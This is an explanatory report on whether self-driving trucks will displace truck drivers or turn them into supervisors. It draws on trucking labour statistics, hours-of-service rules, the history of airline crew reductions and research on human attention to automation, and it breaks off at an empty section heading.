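# Self-driving trucks: will drivers be displaced or become supervisors of automated fleets?

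## What truck drivers do and what a self-driving truck takes over

A self-driving truck is a heavy truck in which software does some or all of the driving, using cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). It is usually a tractor-trailer, a powered tractor that pulls a detachable trailer. In 2025, self-driving trucks began carrying commercial freight on Texas highways with nobody in the driver's seat. Startups developing the technology, including Aurora, Kodiak and Waabi, are confident it is ready to spread. Fong (2026), in *Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?*, thinks open questions about adoption could slow its spread considerably.

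Self-driving trucks could replace drivers, make them supervisors, or push them towards the driving that software does not yet do. Much depends on the kind of trucking, which can mean weeks on the interstates or a daily shuttle between a port and a warehouse.

### Kinds of trucking and the people who work in them

The United States had 2,235,100 jobs for heavy and tractor-trailer truck drivers in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers*. Self-employed people held 7% of them, or roughly 156,000, which is the nearest official measure of owner-operators, drivers who own or lease a truck and work as a business. A newer count of 2,062,040 drivers in May 2025 appears in Office Blues' *Heavy and Tractor-Trailer Truck Drivers Salary*, a web page that republishes the Bureau's data. The newer count leaves out the self-employed, which explains most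 of the gap. Both counts exclude drivers of delivery vans and other light trucks, whom the Bureau classifies as a separate occupation. Gittleman and Monaco (2020) point out in *Truck-Driving Jobs* that people who overlook this distinction often overstate the number of truckers.

Carriers, the companies that haul other people's freight for pay, employed 900,880 heavy-truck drivers in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Truck Transportation*. That is about 44% of all employed drivers. Many of the others work in private fleets, which carry their owners' goods, such as a wholesaler's groceries or a builder's materials.

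For-hire carriers divide the work further. In truckload service, one customer's freight fills the trailer and goes straight from sender to receiver. In less-than-truckload service, several customers share a trailer. Local drivers collect the shipments, workers sort them at a terminal, and "linehaul" drivers take them to the next terminal. Port haulage, or drayage, moves containers between the docks and nearby warehouses or rail yards. Local delivery runs from warehouses to shops and other businesses. Tankers carry liquids, and flatbeds carry loads that do not fit in an enclosed trailer, such as steel or machinery. Drivers who carry hazardous cargo, which is common in tanker work, need a licence endorsement that requires a knowledge test and a background check.

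Sources disagree on how many truck drivers work long-haul. The Bureau of Labor Statistics writes that most tractor-trailer drivers do, but gives no mileage threshold and no count. Gittleman and Monaco conclude that most trucking jobs are short-haul, which they expect to be much harder to automate. *When Is High Turnover Cheaper?* (Burks, Kildegaard and colleagues, 2023) estimates from industry employment data that long-distance truckload firms employ about 20% of tractor-trailer drivers. The long-haul share is probably higher, because linehaul drivers and some private-fleet drivers also cover long distances. Any forecast of job losses depends heavily on the definition of long-haul it uses.

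Pay varies as much as the work. The median employed driver earned $58,640 in May 2025, about 2% more than a year before, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures republished by Office Blues. The median at for-hire carriers was slightly higher, at $60,320. The American Trucking Associations (ATA), the main trade body, reports a much higher median for truckload drivers, $76,420 in 2023 (Transport Topics, *ATA Begins Surveying for 2026 Driver Compensation Study*). The ATA relies on the carriers that answer its survey, so the Bureau's figure is the safer guide to a typical driver. The ATA also says that pay rose again in 2025 (Guthrie, 2026, *Driver pay continues to rise as trucking emerges from a tough four years*). The American Transportation Research Institute, an industry research group, expects wages to rise more slowly than prices in 2026 for the third year running (Truckers News,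 *Driver pay doesn't keep up with inflation; benefits are a leading cost*). Owner-operators' earnings are harder to track, but those who use one business-services firm averaged $71,800 in 2025 (FreightWaves, *ATBS*).

Annual driver turnover averages 44.2% at for-hire carriers and 17.1% in private fleets, according to Wolfe (2026) in *Trucking By the Numbers*. Burks and colleagues find the evidence for a long-term driver shortage unconvincing, though the industry has complained of one for nearly forty years and many people expect driverless trucks to take jobs that nobody wants. Training for the licence takes six or seven weeks, so higher pay ought to bring in new drivers within months. A lasting shortage should also have raised truckers' pay relative to similar trades, yet hourly earnings in long-distance trucking have trailed those in residential construction since about 2000. Burks and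 colleagues argue that managers experience a shortage mostly because drivers quit long-distance truckload firms.

Fong sees a new shortage in 2026, and attributes it to a crackdown on commercial licences for foreign nationals and a stricter emphasis on English. This is compatible with the view of Burks and colleagues, who accept that short-term shortages happen. A driverless truck that enters service in 2026 may well do a job that the carrier was struggling to fill, but that is little evidence that the same would be true in 2032.

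Turnover could also make displacement harder to see, because a carrier that loses four in ten drivers each year can shrink its driving staff by hiring fewer replacements, without dismissing anyone. The monthly job figures showed about 1.47 million people on trucking payrolls in October 2026, including mechanics and office staff but not owner-operators, as FreightWaves' *Truck transportation jobs up year over year for first time since 2023* explains. If owner-operators were the first to lose work, those figures would not show it.

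### A long-haul trip, task by task

O*NET OnLine, the US government's occupational database, lists the tasks drivers do and scores each for importance out of 100. The tasks below come from its entry *Heavy and Tractor-Trailer Truck Drivers* and follow the order of a typical trip.

The driver starts by reading the bill of lading, which describes the cargo and where it is going, and then inspects the truck's mechanical, safety and emergency equipment. Next, the driver couples the tractor to the trailer by backing under it until the fifth wheel, a heavy plate behind the cab, locks on, then connects the air and electrical lines and cranks up the legs that supported the parked trailer. The driver also checks that the cargo is secure, which on a flatbed can involve a lot of physical work with chains, ropes and covers.

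Once on the road, the driver buys fuel, tops up oil, logs working hours, stops at weigh stations and changes the route when conditions require it. If a tyre fails or a light goes out, the driver may repair it at the roadside. Drivers who stop on the shoulder have also had to set out warning triangles behind the trailer. Fong reports that the US Department of Transportation recently allowed autonomous trucking companies to use beacons on the cab instead, so their trucks no longer need a person on board for this task.

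At the destination, the driver backs the trailer up to a loading dock, following signals from the loading crew, and sometimes helps to unload. The customer signs for the goods. The driver checks the empty trailer for damage and clears out any debris. If the customer disputes the delivery or turns up late, the driver handles it in person.

Driving the truck scores 87 on this list, below inspecting the load (91), getting a signature (90) and coupling (88). Driving is not a minor part of the job, because the scores measure importance rather than hours, and operating vehicles comes top in a separate ranking of broad work activities on the same page. But the scores do show how much other work remains when software does the driving. A self-driving system can take on the highway miles, much of the navigation and perhaps the manoeuvre into the dock, but it cannot connect an air line, tighten a chain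 or change a tyre. Somebody else has to do those tasks, or the carrier has to redesign the trip so that they happen only where workers are already present.

### Who is responsible at Level 2 and Level 4

Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5 on the Society of Automotive Engineers scale, depending on who must act when something goes wrong.

At Level 2, the software steers and controls the truck's speed while the driver watches the road. If the truck comes up to a highway lane closed for roadworks and the software does not react to the cones, the driver has to notice and brake, possibly without any warning from the system. The driver is responsible the whole time, including on the empty highway before the roadworks.

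At Level 4, the software has to detect the cones, slow down and change lanes. If it cannot find a safe path, it has to bring the truck to a safe stop without relying on anyone in the cab. It may request remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere answers a question or approves a plan but does not steer. Steering and braking from a distance is called remote driving. This all applies only on the routes and in the conditions for which the developer has cleared the system. If fog is thicker than the system's limit, the truck has to stop, even though a human driver might have slowed down and carried on. Responsibility here means responsibility for the driving, not liability for a crash, which is a matter for the courts.

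Level 3 lies between the two. The software drives, but a person stays on board to take over when the software can't handle a situation. Fong writes that the industry would like to avoid settling at this level. The commercial reason is that a carrier with a Level 3 truck still has to pay a driver. A Level 5 truck would drive anywhere, in all conditions, with no remote help, but according to Fong hardly anyone expects that soon.

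### Hours of service and a two-day trip

Much of the commercial interest in driverless trucks comes from federal hours-of-service rules, which limit how long a trucker may work. According to the *Summary of Hours of Service Regulations* from the FMCSA, the federal truck safety agency, a trucker may drive for at most 11 hours after 10 consecutive hours off duty. All of that driving must fall within 14 hours of coming on duty, and breaks do not stop the 14-hour clock. After 8 hours of driving, the trucker must take a 30-minute break from driving.

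Suppose a driver has to haul a load 1,000 miles at an average of 55 miles an hour, ignoring fuel stops. The driver comes on duty at 6 a.m. on Monday, spends half an hour on inspection and coupling, and drives from 6.30 a.m. to 2.30 p.m. After the half-hour break, the driver continues for three more hours and stops at 6 p.m., having covered 605 miles. The truck then stands still for 10 hours. At 4 a.m. on Tuesday the driver comes back on duty, inspects the truck again, leaves at 4.30 and covers the remaining 395 miles by about 11.40 a.m.

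A driverless truck that left at the same time and kept the same average speed would arrive at about 12.40 a.m. on Tuesday, 11 hours earlier. Carriers can already get close to that with a team of two drivers, one of whom sleeps behind the cab while the other drives, but they must pay both. Level 2 saves none of this time, because the person behind the wheel is still driving and the hours still count toward the legal limit.

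With a human driver, a loading delay can grow by the time the load arrives. If the sender loads the truck four hours late on Monday, the truck leaves at 10.30 a.m. and the driver's 14-hour window closes at 8 p.m., after only 9 hours of driving. The load then arrives at about 4.10 p.m. on Tuesday, four and a half hours late.

Drivers may split the 10 hours off into two periods if they spend at least 7 hours in a row in the sleeper berth and take at least 2 hours in the other period. In bad weather or other adverse conditions, they may extend both the driving limit and the 14-hour window by up to 2 hours. They also may not drive after 60 hours on duty in 7 days, or 70 hours in 8 days, until they have taken enough time off. A break of 34 hours resets the count. Local drivers who stay within 150 air miles of base and return within 14 hours do not have to keep the usual log.

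### Transfer hubs and endpoint operation

A carrier can fit a driverless truck into this trip in two ways. One uses transfer hubs, which are yards near the highway. A local driver collects the loaded trailer from the sender and takes it to the first yard, where workers uncouple it, attach it to a driverless tractor and inspect the combination. The driverless truck runs to a second yard, where another local driver picks up the trailer and delivers it. The software drives only on the highway and a few roads near the yards, leaving city streets, awkward docks and customers to the local drivers.

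In endpoint operation, the driverless truck runs from one customer's facility to another's. This removes the cost of the two yards and the time spent changing tractors, but the software must handle local roads, gates and busy yards. Staff at each end must take over inspection, coupling and paperwork.

The choice between hubs and endpoint operation matters a great deal to drivers. Suppose the 1,000-mile trip has a 25-mile local leg at each end, and each leg takes two hours, including coupling and paperwork. With hubs, the load needs four hours of drivers' work, compared with about nineteen, including inspections, for a single long-haul driver. The hub system therefore keeps truck drivers employed and lets them sleep at home, but requires far fewer of their hours per load. Endpoint operation requires no truck drivers, though it adds some work for people in the yards.

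### Four outcomes for the driver

The driver's job may disappear, which is the most likely result where driverless trucks cover the whole route and freight does not grow enough to keep existing drivers busy. This could happen without layoffs because many drivers already leave each year.

The driver may stay in the cab and supervise. At Level 2 this person is still the driver, with the same licence, responsibility and limit on hours. Some Level 4 trucks also carry an observer, who is not expected to drive. The observer's job is less secure, because the truck can run without one.

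A driver may also supervise from a control room. The number of people this can employ depends on the supervision ratio, which is the number of trucks one remote worker oversees at a time. Staffing one desk around the clock takes just over four people working 40-hour weeks. At ten trucks per desk, ten driverless trucks would need about four remote workers, compared with ten drivers for ten ordinary trucks with one driver each.

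The driver may instead move to other driving, such as the local legs at a transfer hub, less-than-truckload pickup, tankers or flatbeds. The effect on income depends on the job. Less-than-truckload pickup and delivery paid an average of $37.95 an hour in 2025, according to Truckers News. That is about $79,000 for a year of 40-hour weeks. The median delivery driver in a van or light truck earned $42,770 in 2024, about a quarter less than the median heavy-truck driver.

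## What autopilot did to airline crews

Optimists about drivers' jobs often point to airlines, which have used automation for far longer than trucking companies. In the 1940s, long overseas flights had five people in the cockpit: two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Autopilots now do most of the flying, but airliners still have two pilots, and the world has many more airline pilots than in the 1940s.

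### From five people to two

Airlines cut the radio operator first. Long-distance messages used to travel in Morse code, which took a trained person to send and read. After the Second World War, voice radio improved enough for pilots to speak to the ground themselves, and most Western airlines had stopped carrying radio operators by about 1960.

Navigators worked out an aircraft's position over the oceans, partly by measuring the height of stars with a sextant. During the 1960s airlines began to replace them with Doppler radar, which measures speed and drift over the ground. Inertial navigation, which calculates position from the aircraft's own movements, made navigators unnecessary on the new long-haul jets of around 1970. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes the flight management computer in later airliners. Pilots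 enter the whole route in advance, and the computer calculates distances, times and fuel and directs the aircraft from one waypoint to the next. Some radio operators and navigators retrained as pilots or moved to jobs on the ground, though good figures are hard to find.

The flight engineer looked after the engines, fuel and electrical systems. The job existed as much because of regulation as because of the machinery, judging by the history in McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf's *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (1981). Two-person crews became the norm on US domestic airliners in 1933. That year Pan American began carrying mechanics on some of its planes to make repairs at remote stops, and by 1935 its flying boats had a formal engineer's station. In 1948 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, required a flight engineer on every transport aircraft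 with a take-off weight above 80,000 pounds. Most manufacturers had opposed a third crew member, and airline representatives had argued that domestic flights no longer needed the engineer's work. The first big American jets, the Boeing 707 and Douglas DC-8, therefore had three-person cockpit crews.

In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) dropped the weight rule and began judging each new design by the workload it put on the crew. It approved the DC-9 for a two-person crew that year and the Boeing 737 in 1967. Most larger jets kept the engineer until the 1980s, when digital systems took over much of the monitoring. On a Boeing 747-400, for example, an alerting system identifies failures and recommends how to respond to many of them.

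The engineers' fate depended on an earlier dispute over who should sit in the third seat. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main US pilots' union, wanted a pilot there, while the flight engineers' union wanted to keep it for engineers, many of whom had trained as mechanics. In 1961 the National Mediation Board, which handles airline labour disputes, sided with the pilots at one airline, which set off labour action at others. At most large US airlines, the seat eventually went to people with pilot's licences. Some engineers retrained, and some who went on strike lost their jobs.

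By the 1980s, airlines were cutting the flight engineer's post, but it was often held by a junior pilot in a first job who could move up to copilot. The post also disappeared gradually, because older jets with three-person crews stayed in service for years. Flight engineers who had started as mechanics had fared worse, because their skills did not qualify them to be captains or copilots.

### The fight over the third seat

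ALPA also fought to keep three people in the 737 cockpit. ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard* attributes the original three-person crew to Boeing and says the company was responding partly to union policy. But the FAA had approved the aircraft for two, and the union won the third crew member in arbitration. In 1970 arbitrators gave United Air Lines' pilots a three-person crew for the length of their next contract, and three other airlines followed. Pilots at one of them, Wien, went on strike in 1977 when the company cut the crew to two. By 1979 only United and Western still flew the 737 with three.

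The argument peaked over the DC-9-80, a longer version of the DC-9 that the FAA approved in August 1980 to fly with a crew of two. The government averted a pilots' walkout on March 2, 1981 by agreeing to appoint a task force, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*. President Reagan set it up three days later. Its members (a former head of the FAA, a NASA flight operations chief and an Air Force general) had 120 days to report.

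ALPA and the flight engineers argued that a third person added a margin of safety when work piled up, watched for other aircraft, and could help if a pilot fell ill, though they did not generally claim that two-person jets were unsafe. They also said that automated systems were less reliable than manufacturers claimed and often added to the workload. Manufacturers and airlines replied that the systems had been shown to work, and that a third person with little to do could become bored and distract the others.

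Accident statistics did not settle whether jets needed a third crew member. A Boeing study found that jets with two-person crews had the better record. A critic at Western Airlines objected that Boeing's method of deciding which accidents involved crew error had skewed the result, and got the opposite answer using the official accident causes. An earlier study by United and ALPA had found that the third person spotted significantly more traffic, and more missed procedures, than either pilot. McLucas and colleagues noticed that pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to.

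The task force concluded unanimously that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that safety did not justify adding a third. It thought the same might also be true of the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, which were still in development. In 1980, two-person jets made 42% of US scheduled passenger departures, and there was no fatal accident in more than four million such departures that year. The task force found that two-person jets were at least as safe as three-person jets, but it did not credit smaller crews with the 1980 record. It also concluded that the way to reduce distractions was to keep them out of the cockpit. ALPA later accepted two-person crews, and the new jets entered service with two pilots.

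### More pilots with smaller crews

Air traffic grew fast enough to outweigh the cut in crews from three people to two. US airlines carried roughly 300 million passengers in 1980 and about 926 million in 2019. Over the same period, the number of people with an airline transport pilot's licence, the highest grade, rose from about 70,000 to about 165,000, according to FAA records. That rise overstates the growth in jobs, because copilots at US airlines have needed the licence only since 2013 and some holders do not fly for airlines. Still, 50% more flying would have been enough to keep the same number of crew employed, and passenger numbers tripled.

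Pilots benefited from that growth, but smaller crews probably contributed little to it. Rising incomes, more efficient jets and competition after the US deregulated its airlines in 1978 did much more to fill aircraft.

Truckers would need a much bigger boom in freight where driverless trucks take over the highway miles. In the earlier example of a 1,000-mile trip with transfer hubs, drivers' work fell from about nineteen hours per load to four. Long-haul freight would have to grow to about 4.75 times its present volume to keep those drivers working the same total hours.

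Cheaper freight alone is unlikely to produce that. Drivers' pay and benefits made up about 44% of the cost of running a truck in 2024, according to the American Transportation Research Institute. Cutting 15 of the 19 hours would save about 35% of the total if the technology and the hubs cost nothing. If carriers passed all of this saving on to customers, and customers spent as much on trucking as before, they would ship about 54% more, but drivers' hours would still fall by about two-thirds. Shipping could grow less than this, since transport is a modest part of the price of most goods, or more if freight moves from rail to trucks.

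The outlook is better for truck driving as a whole. Burks and colleagues put the share of drivers at long-distance truckload firms at a fifth. If that is the share who work in long-haul, losing 15 of every 19 long-haul hours would remove about 16% of all drivers' work. A rise of about 19% in freight of every kind would replace that work, and ordinary economic growth could supply it over a decade or so. But the true long-haul share is probably higher, and the new work might not go to the drivers who lost theirs. Viscelli (2020), who has interviewed developers, truckers and carriers about automation, expects jobs to concentrate around cities, at the expense of long-haul drivers in rural areas.

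### Watching a system that rarely fails

The pilots who remained have spent more of their time supervising, which is harder than it looks. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that automation leaves people to check that the system is working and take over when it is not. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and thinking skill to work out what has gone wrong. Both skills fade without practice, and operators get less practice as the automation improves.

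Bainbridge cited experiments in which even motivated people could not watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. She also pointed out that it is odd to install a machine because it does a job better than a person, then ask the person to judge whether it is doing the job well. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that switching from watching to controlling takes time.

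Casner and colleagues tested how well these worries apply to airline pilots. They put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged 17,844 flying hours, in a NASA simulator for about five hours each. The pilots flew with full automation, then by hand while following a display that showed them what to do, then by hand without that guidance. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether the pilot was thinking about the flight or something else.

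Only 2 of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with all the automation off, but their steering skills had held up well and few strayed far from their course. They made more speed and height errors when flying the arrival by hand, though the difference was not statistically significant. In the busiest phase, when a pilot abandons a landing and climbs away, they missed 38% of their speed targets while following the guidance display and 6% without it. They had more trouble mixing automatic and manual control than flying with the basic instruments.

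The pilots did worse on the thinking tasks. When they had to navigate without the flight management computer, 7 of the 16 misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, 6 then flew the wrong heading, and 3 descended below the permitted height. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

The experimenters also disabled the failure alerts and introduced faults. With a faulty altimeter, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 checked it against the other altimeters, and 12 drifted more than 300 feet from their assigned height. When every airspeed reading failed, 15 of the 16 slowed the aircraft until the stall warning went off, meaning the wings were close to losing lift. Half the pilots set it off four or more times.

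The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with full automation, compared with about 7% when they flew by hand without guidance. Those whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors and triggered more stall warnings. This is consistent with the idea that inattention during automated flight erodes skill, but a single test of 16 volunteers cannot prove it. Some pilots may be both less attentive and less able, and the silent second pilot made the task harder than a normal flight. There is stronger evidence that very experienced pilots can keep their steering skill and still lose track of what the aircraft is doing.

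Fatigue makes it even harder to pay attention. In a 2026 survey of 7,200 pilots for the European Cockpit Association, a pilots' group, 76% said they had briefly fallen asleep on duty without meaning to in the past month (The Brussels Times, *Three-quarters of European pilots report cockpit microsleeps, survey finds*, 2026). The association opposes smaller crews, and tired pilots may have been more likely to respond, but the figure is still high enough to matter for any plan that relies on someone staying alert.

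### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic with 228 people on board. The captain was resting, and two copilots were at the controls. At about 2:10 a.m. UTC, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode with less protection against stalling. According to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), the BEA, the French accident investigator, found that these events and the pilots' "inappropriate control inputs" were among the causes.

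Nothing was wrong with the engines or wings. The crew could have held a standard nose angle and engine power for the minute or so it took the readings to recover. Instead, the copilot who was flying pulled the nose up. According to BEA's *Final Report* (2012), the aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000, lost speed and stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The pilots had to lower the nose to recover, but they never realized the aircraft had stalled. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and did not realize it in time either. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection.

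The accident closely matches Bainbridge's account of taking over. The automation had flown the aircraft through hours of easy cruise and disconnected when the situation became confusing. The copilots first had to work out what had failed, at night, with unreliable instruments. The nose-up input was also a basic handling error at high altitude, where pilots rarely fly by hand, so the crash partly conflicts with the finding that steering skill lasts. A second pilot was present, and later a third, but the aircraft still crashed. One crash is little evidence of how often this happens, and airliners have become much safer over the decades in which automation has spread.

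### Proposals to fly with one pilot

In 2022 an association of aircraft manufacturers asked the UN's aviation body for a plan to allow one pilot at the controls during the less critical parts of a flight (Fortune, 2022). Airbus was also studying whether two pilots could replace three on long-haul flights. One would sleep during the cruise while the other flew alone, an arrangement called extended minimum-crew operations. Flights with only one pilot on board are a more distant prospect.

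The European Union's safety agency, EASA, commissioned a study of whether such flights could be as safe as ordinary ones. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) drew on research literature, interviews, a survey and two sets of simulator experiments in which one pilot flew alone for up to two and a half hours.

Researchers found several jobs that the second pilot does and that current equipment cannot match. One is noticing when a colleague falls ill, which took a fellow pilot an average of 90 seconds in one simulation. Sensors are not yet as accurate, especially when the illness is partial or subtle. Another is checking decisions. In one experiment, a lone pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion and corrected the mistake only after the other pilot came back. A resting pilot cannot simply wake up and take over, because grogginess can last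 up to 35 minutes. A pilot alone in the cockpit also cannot leave to use the toilet.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They did not show that flying with one pilot would cause more crashes, and manufacturers had not given them details of some of the systems meant to support a lone pilot. EASA responded by concentrating on new cockpit technology for two-pilot flights. The technology would have to prove useful there before the agency considered smaller crews. EASA had already moved its target for a decision from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*).

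Opposition has grown since then, with unions of cabin crew, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers joining the pilots' campaign in December 2026, according to ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*. The FAA has also tightened its rules for some small jets, ending exemptions on September 29, 2026 that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citations designed for two (Htin, 2026, *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft*).

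### Does the comparison work for trucks?

Viscelli found in 2020 that large trucking companies favoured a system in which the truck drives itself on the highway and a driver on board handles local roads, fuel, customers and emergencies. The companies often compared this to an aircraft's autopilot. The system would let a truck run longer each day without the expense of transfer hubs. Clevenger's trade-press column *The Future Is Autonomous, Not Jobless* reassured new drivers that they might use an "autopilot mode" on the highway or move to supporting trucks from an office.

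Cruising on an interstate resembles cruising in an airliner because both are long, repetitive and easier to automate than either end of the trip. Aviation shows that people can keep a well-paid job for decades after machines take over most of its hours, because people are still needed to do the remaining work and take responsibility. It also shows that an industry can phase out a job slowly as it retires old vehicles. The parallel is closest for Level 2 trucks, where the driver stays responsible, and the research on attention applies directly to those drivers.

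The flight engineer or navigator is the better parallel for the driver of a Level 4 truck that runs with nobody on board. Automation took over nearly all of their work in the air, and the airlines stopped carrying them. Automating the driving leaves more of a trucker's job undone, but people at each end of the route can do much of what remains.

The financial incentive to remove people is also far stronger in trucking. Pilots' pay and benefits are roughly a tenth of operating costs at large US airlines in the mid-2020s, so removing one of the two pilots would save about 5%. A driver accounts for about 44% of the cost of running a truck. Savings in both industries depend partly on working-time rules. Rutten and colleagues did not expect lone cruising to benefit airlines economically unless regulators allowed longer duty periods, and saw no sign that they would. Viscelli argues that keeping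 a driver in a self-driving truck will probably cost too much if the hours when software drives still count as working time. Such rules would give airlines a reason to keep their current crews, but a trucking company can respond by removing the driver.

A truck can also stop if its software fails, while an aircraft has to keep flying until a person or a computer lands it. This is the most important technical reason for keeping a pilot on board, and it doesn't apply to trucks on most highways. Stopping still carries some risk, because other vehicles can hit a truck on the shoulder, and it makes the load late.

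People in trucks usually have less time to react than pilots do. The Air France crew had more than four minutes, although pilots near the ground can have only seconds. A truck at 65 miles an hour covers 500 feet in just over five seconds. Supervising a Level 2 truck is therefore more demanding than supervising an autopilot during cruise. The short reaction time also makes a human backup less useful at Level 4, because someone who has stopped paying attention, or who is watching from a distant control room, can rarely take over in time. The software has to handle emergencies itself, and once it can, there is less reason to pay someone to sit in the cab.

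Airlines have a commercial reason to keep two pilots, since many people would be reluctant to fly with fewer. That reason does not apply to freight, but the European rule requires two pilots on all commercial jets, including cargo aircraft, so passengers' reluctance cannot be the whole explanation. A crashing cargo aircraft also endangers people on the ground, much as a truck endangers others on the road.

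Automation is easier in the air, where controllers keep airliners apart and pilots follow agreed routes and procedures. Trucks have to deal with drivers of every skill level, roadworks and debris. This makes driverless trucks harder to build than the comparison with aircraft suggests, and for now it protects drivers' jobs. That protection would not last if software could handle ordinary traffic, and developers are already working on this on chosen routes.

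Before an aircraft enters service, its manufacturer must show the FAA that the proposed crew can handle the workload, whereas US truck makers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal test determines how many people a truck needs. Airline pilots in the United States generally need 1,500 hours of flying to qualify, compared with six or seven weeks of training for a trucker. Viscelli found that large carriers could already provide cheaper service with drivers who had six months' experience than with veterans. He expects a highway autopilot to make the job less skilled, which would hold down pay even for drivers who keep their jobs.

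Pilots have also kept a strong union. ALPA's threat of a walkout led to a presidential inquiry, and its contracts kept a third person in the cockpit of United's 737s for more than a decade after the FAA had approved the aircraft for two. Truckers had comparable strength when the Teamsters union negotiated a single contract with all the large carriers. After Congress deregulated trucking in 1980, many businesses found ways to avoid the union. According to Viscelli, the average trucker in the 1970s earned more than $100,000 a year in 2020 dollars, about twice what the companies most likely to automate paid in 2020. Most long-haul truckload drivers now have no union contract that could slow automation or make carriers pay for retraining.

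## Drivers who stay in the cab and supervise

If a trucker's job came to resemble an airline pilot's, the trucker would drive to the highway, hand over to the software for several hours and take the wheel again near the destination. Every truck would still have a driver. Whether this would be a good job depends largely on what drivers are allowed to do during the highway hours and whether the carrier has to pay for that time.

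### Autopilot or exit-to-exit

Viscelli, a sociologist at the University of Pennsylvania, thought in 2020 that two designs were the most plausible. One is the transfer-hub system, which he calls "exit-to-exit driverless" because nobody is on board on the interstate. The other, which he calls "autopilot", keeps one driver in the truck for the whole trip, and large carriers preferred it.

Exit-to-exit could benefit the public more. Local trucks could be electric, carriers could build highway tractors for steady high speeds, and local drivers could make their deliveries outside rush hour. But carriers and their customers would pay for it. A load that now needs one truck, one driver and one carrier would need three trucks, two drivers and up to three carriers, and would make two extra stops. Somebody would also have to buy land for the yards and staff them. Autopilot avoids these costs, so Viscelli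 expected carriers to choose it if drivers' time was cheap enough and governments didn't intervene.

He argues that the cost of autopilot depends on labour law. Hours-of-service rules limit how long the driver can stay on duty, and minimum-wage law determines which hours the carrier must pay for. The minimum wage does not cover independent contractors, and carriers do not pay for their unemployment insurance or workers' compensation. A carrier that could treat the highway hours as rest, or the driver as a contractor, could keep a truck moving for most of the day and night with one poorly paid person on board. Otherwise, he thinks, autopilot would probably be too expensive.

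### Does riding in a self-driving truck count as work?

Federal hours-of-service rules count all time in or on a truck as on-duty time, with a few exceptions, according to the definition reproduced by J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher. Rest in a parked truck or in the sleeper berth is exempt. Time in the passenger seat of a moving truck is exempt for up to three hours, if it comes immediately before or after at least seven hours in the berth. A driver who spent all day reading in the passenger seat would therefore be on duty, even if the software never needed help.

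FMCSA's *Safe Integration of Automated Driving Systems-Equipped Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2019) gave a preliminary view of how people should log their time with Level 4 trucks. A person at the controls, whether in the driver's seat or at a remote desk, would be driving. Someone who is working but not responsible for taking control would be on duty but not driving. Someone in the sleeper berth could log the time as rest, as the off-shift member of a two-driver team does.

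There is less dispute about lower levels of automation. In *Safe Integration of Automated Driving Systems (ADS)-Equipped Commercial Motor Vehicles (CMVs)* (2023), FMCSA saw no need to change its rules for Levels 0 to 3, because a licensed driver must sit behind the wheel at all times. Time spent supervising a Level 2 or Level 3 truck counts as driving time.

FMCSA has not turned its view of Level 4 into a rule. It planned to publish a proposal in August 2026 but had not done so by September 3, when the Department of Transportation released its automated-vehicle strategy, according to *What DOT's Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026). *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reported that the department was still working on the regulations in late October. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) would have FMCSA lift the hours-of-service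 rules for trucks that drive themselves "without a human driver on board", but those rules would still apply to drivers who supervise from the cab.

It is unresolved whether a driver who is on call in the berth counts as resting. Viscelli imagines a self-driving truck approaching a disabled vehicle that blocks part of the lane, with flares, debris and emergency workers in the road. When the software signals for help, an alarm could bring the driver from the berth to the wheel, which would be simpler and cheaper than having someone steer remotely from a command centre. But the hours rules count time in the berth as rest because the driver has no duties there, and having to answer an alarm is a duty. The driver may also sleep badly while waiting for it.

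A separate law governs pay. The US Department of Labor defines work more broadly than FMCSA does, and has long held that workers who are "engaged to wait" are working. In October 2018 a federal court in Arkansas ruled that long-haul drivers were entitled to the minimum wage for at least 16 hours a day. In July 2019 the Labor Department sided with the carriers, issuing guidance that off-duty time in a sleeper berth is presumed to be unpaid.

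In December 2023, a federal appeals court, the First Circuit, ruled that CRST, a large carrier, had to count the time a driver on a two-person team spent in the sleeper berth as paid work once it passed eight hours in a 24-hour period. Wisconsin Law Journal (2024) reports that one driver, Juan Carlos Montoya, earned $333.88 for 33 hours, or $10.12 an hour. Counting the extra berth time raised his total to 48.61 hours and lowered his pay to $6.87 an hour, below the federal minimum of $7.25.

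A driver who rests while software drives is in much the same position as Montoya was while his partner drove. However, the ruling binds federal courts only in four New England states and Puerto Rico, and it concerns the minimum wage. Rhodes (2024) points out in *Trucking Service Must Pay Drivers Waiting in Sleeper Berths* that most long-haul drivers have no right to overtime pay.

### The same 1,000 miles with different people in the cab

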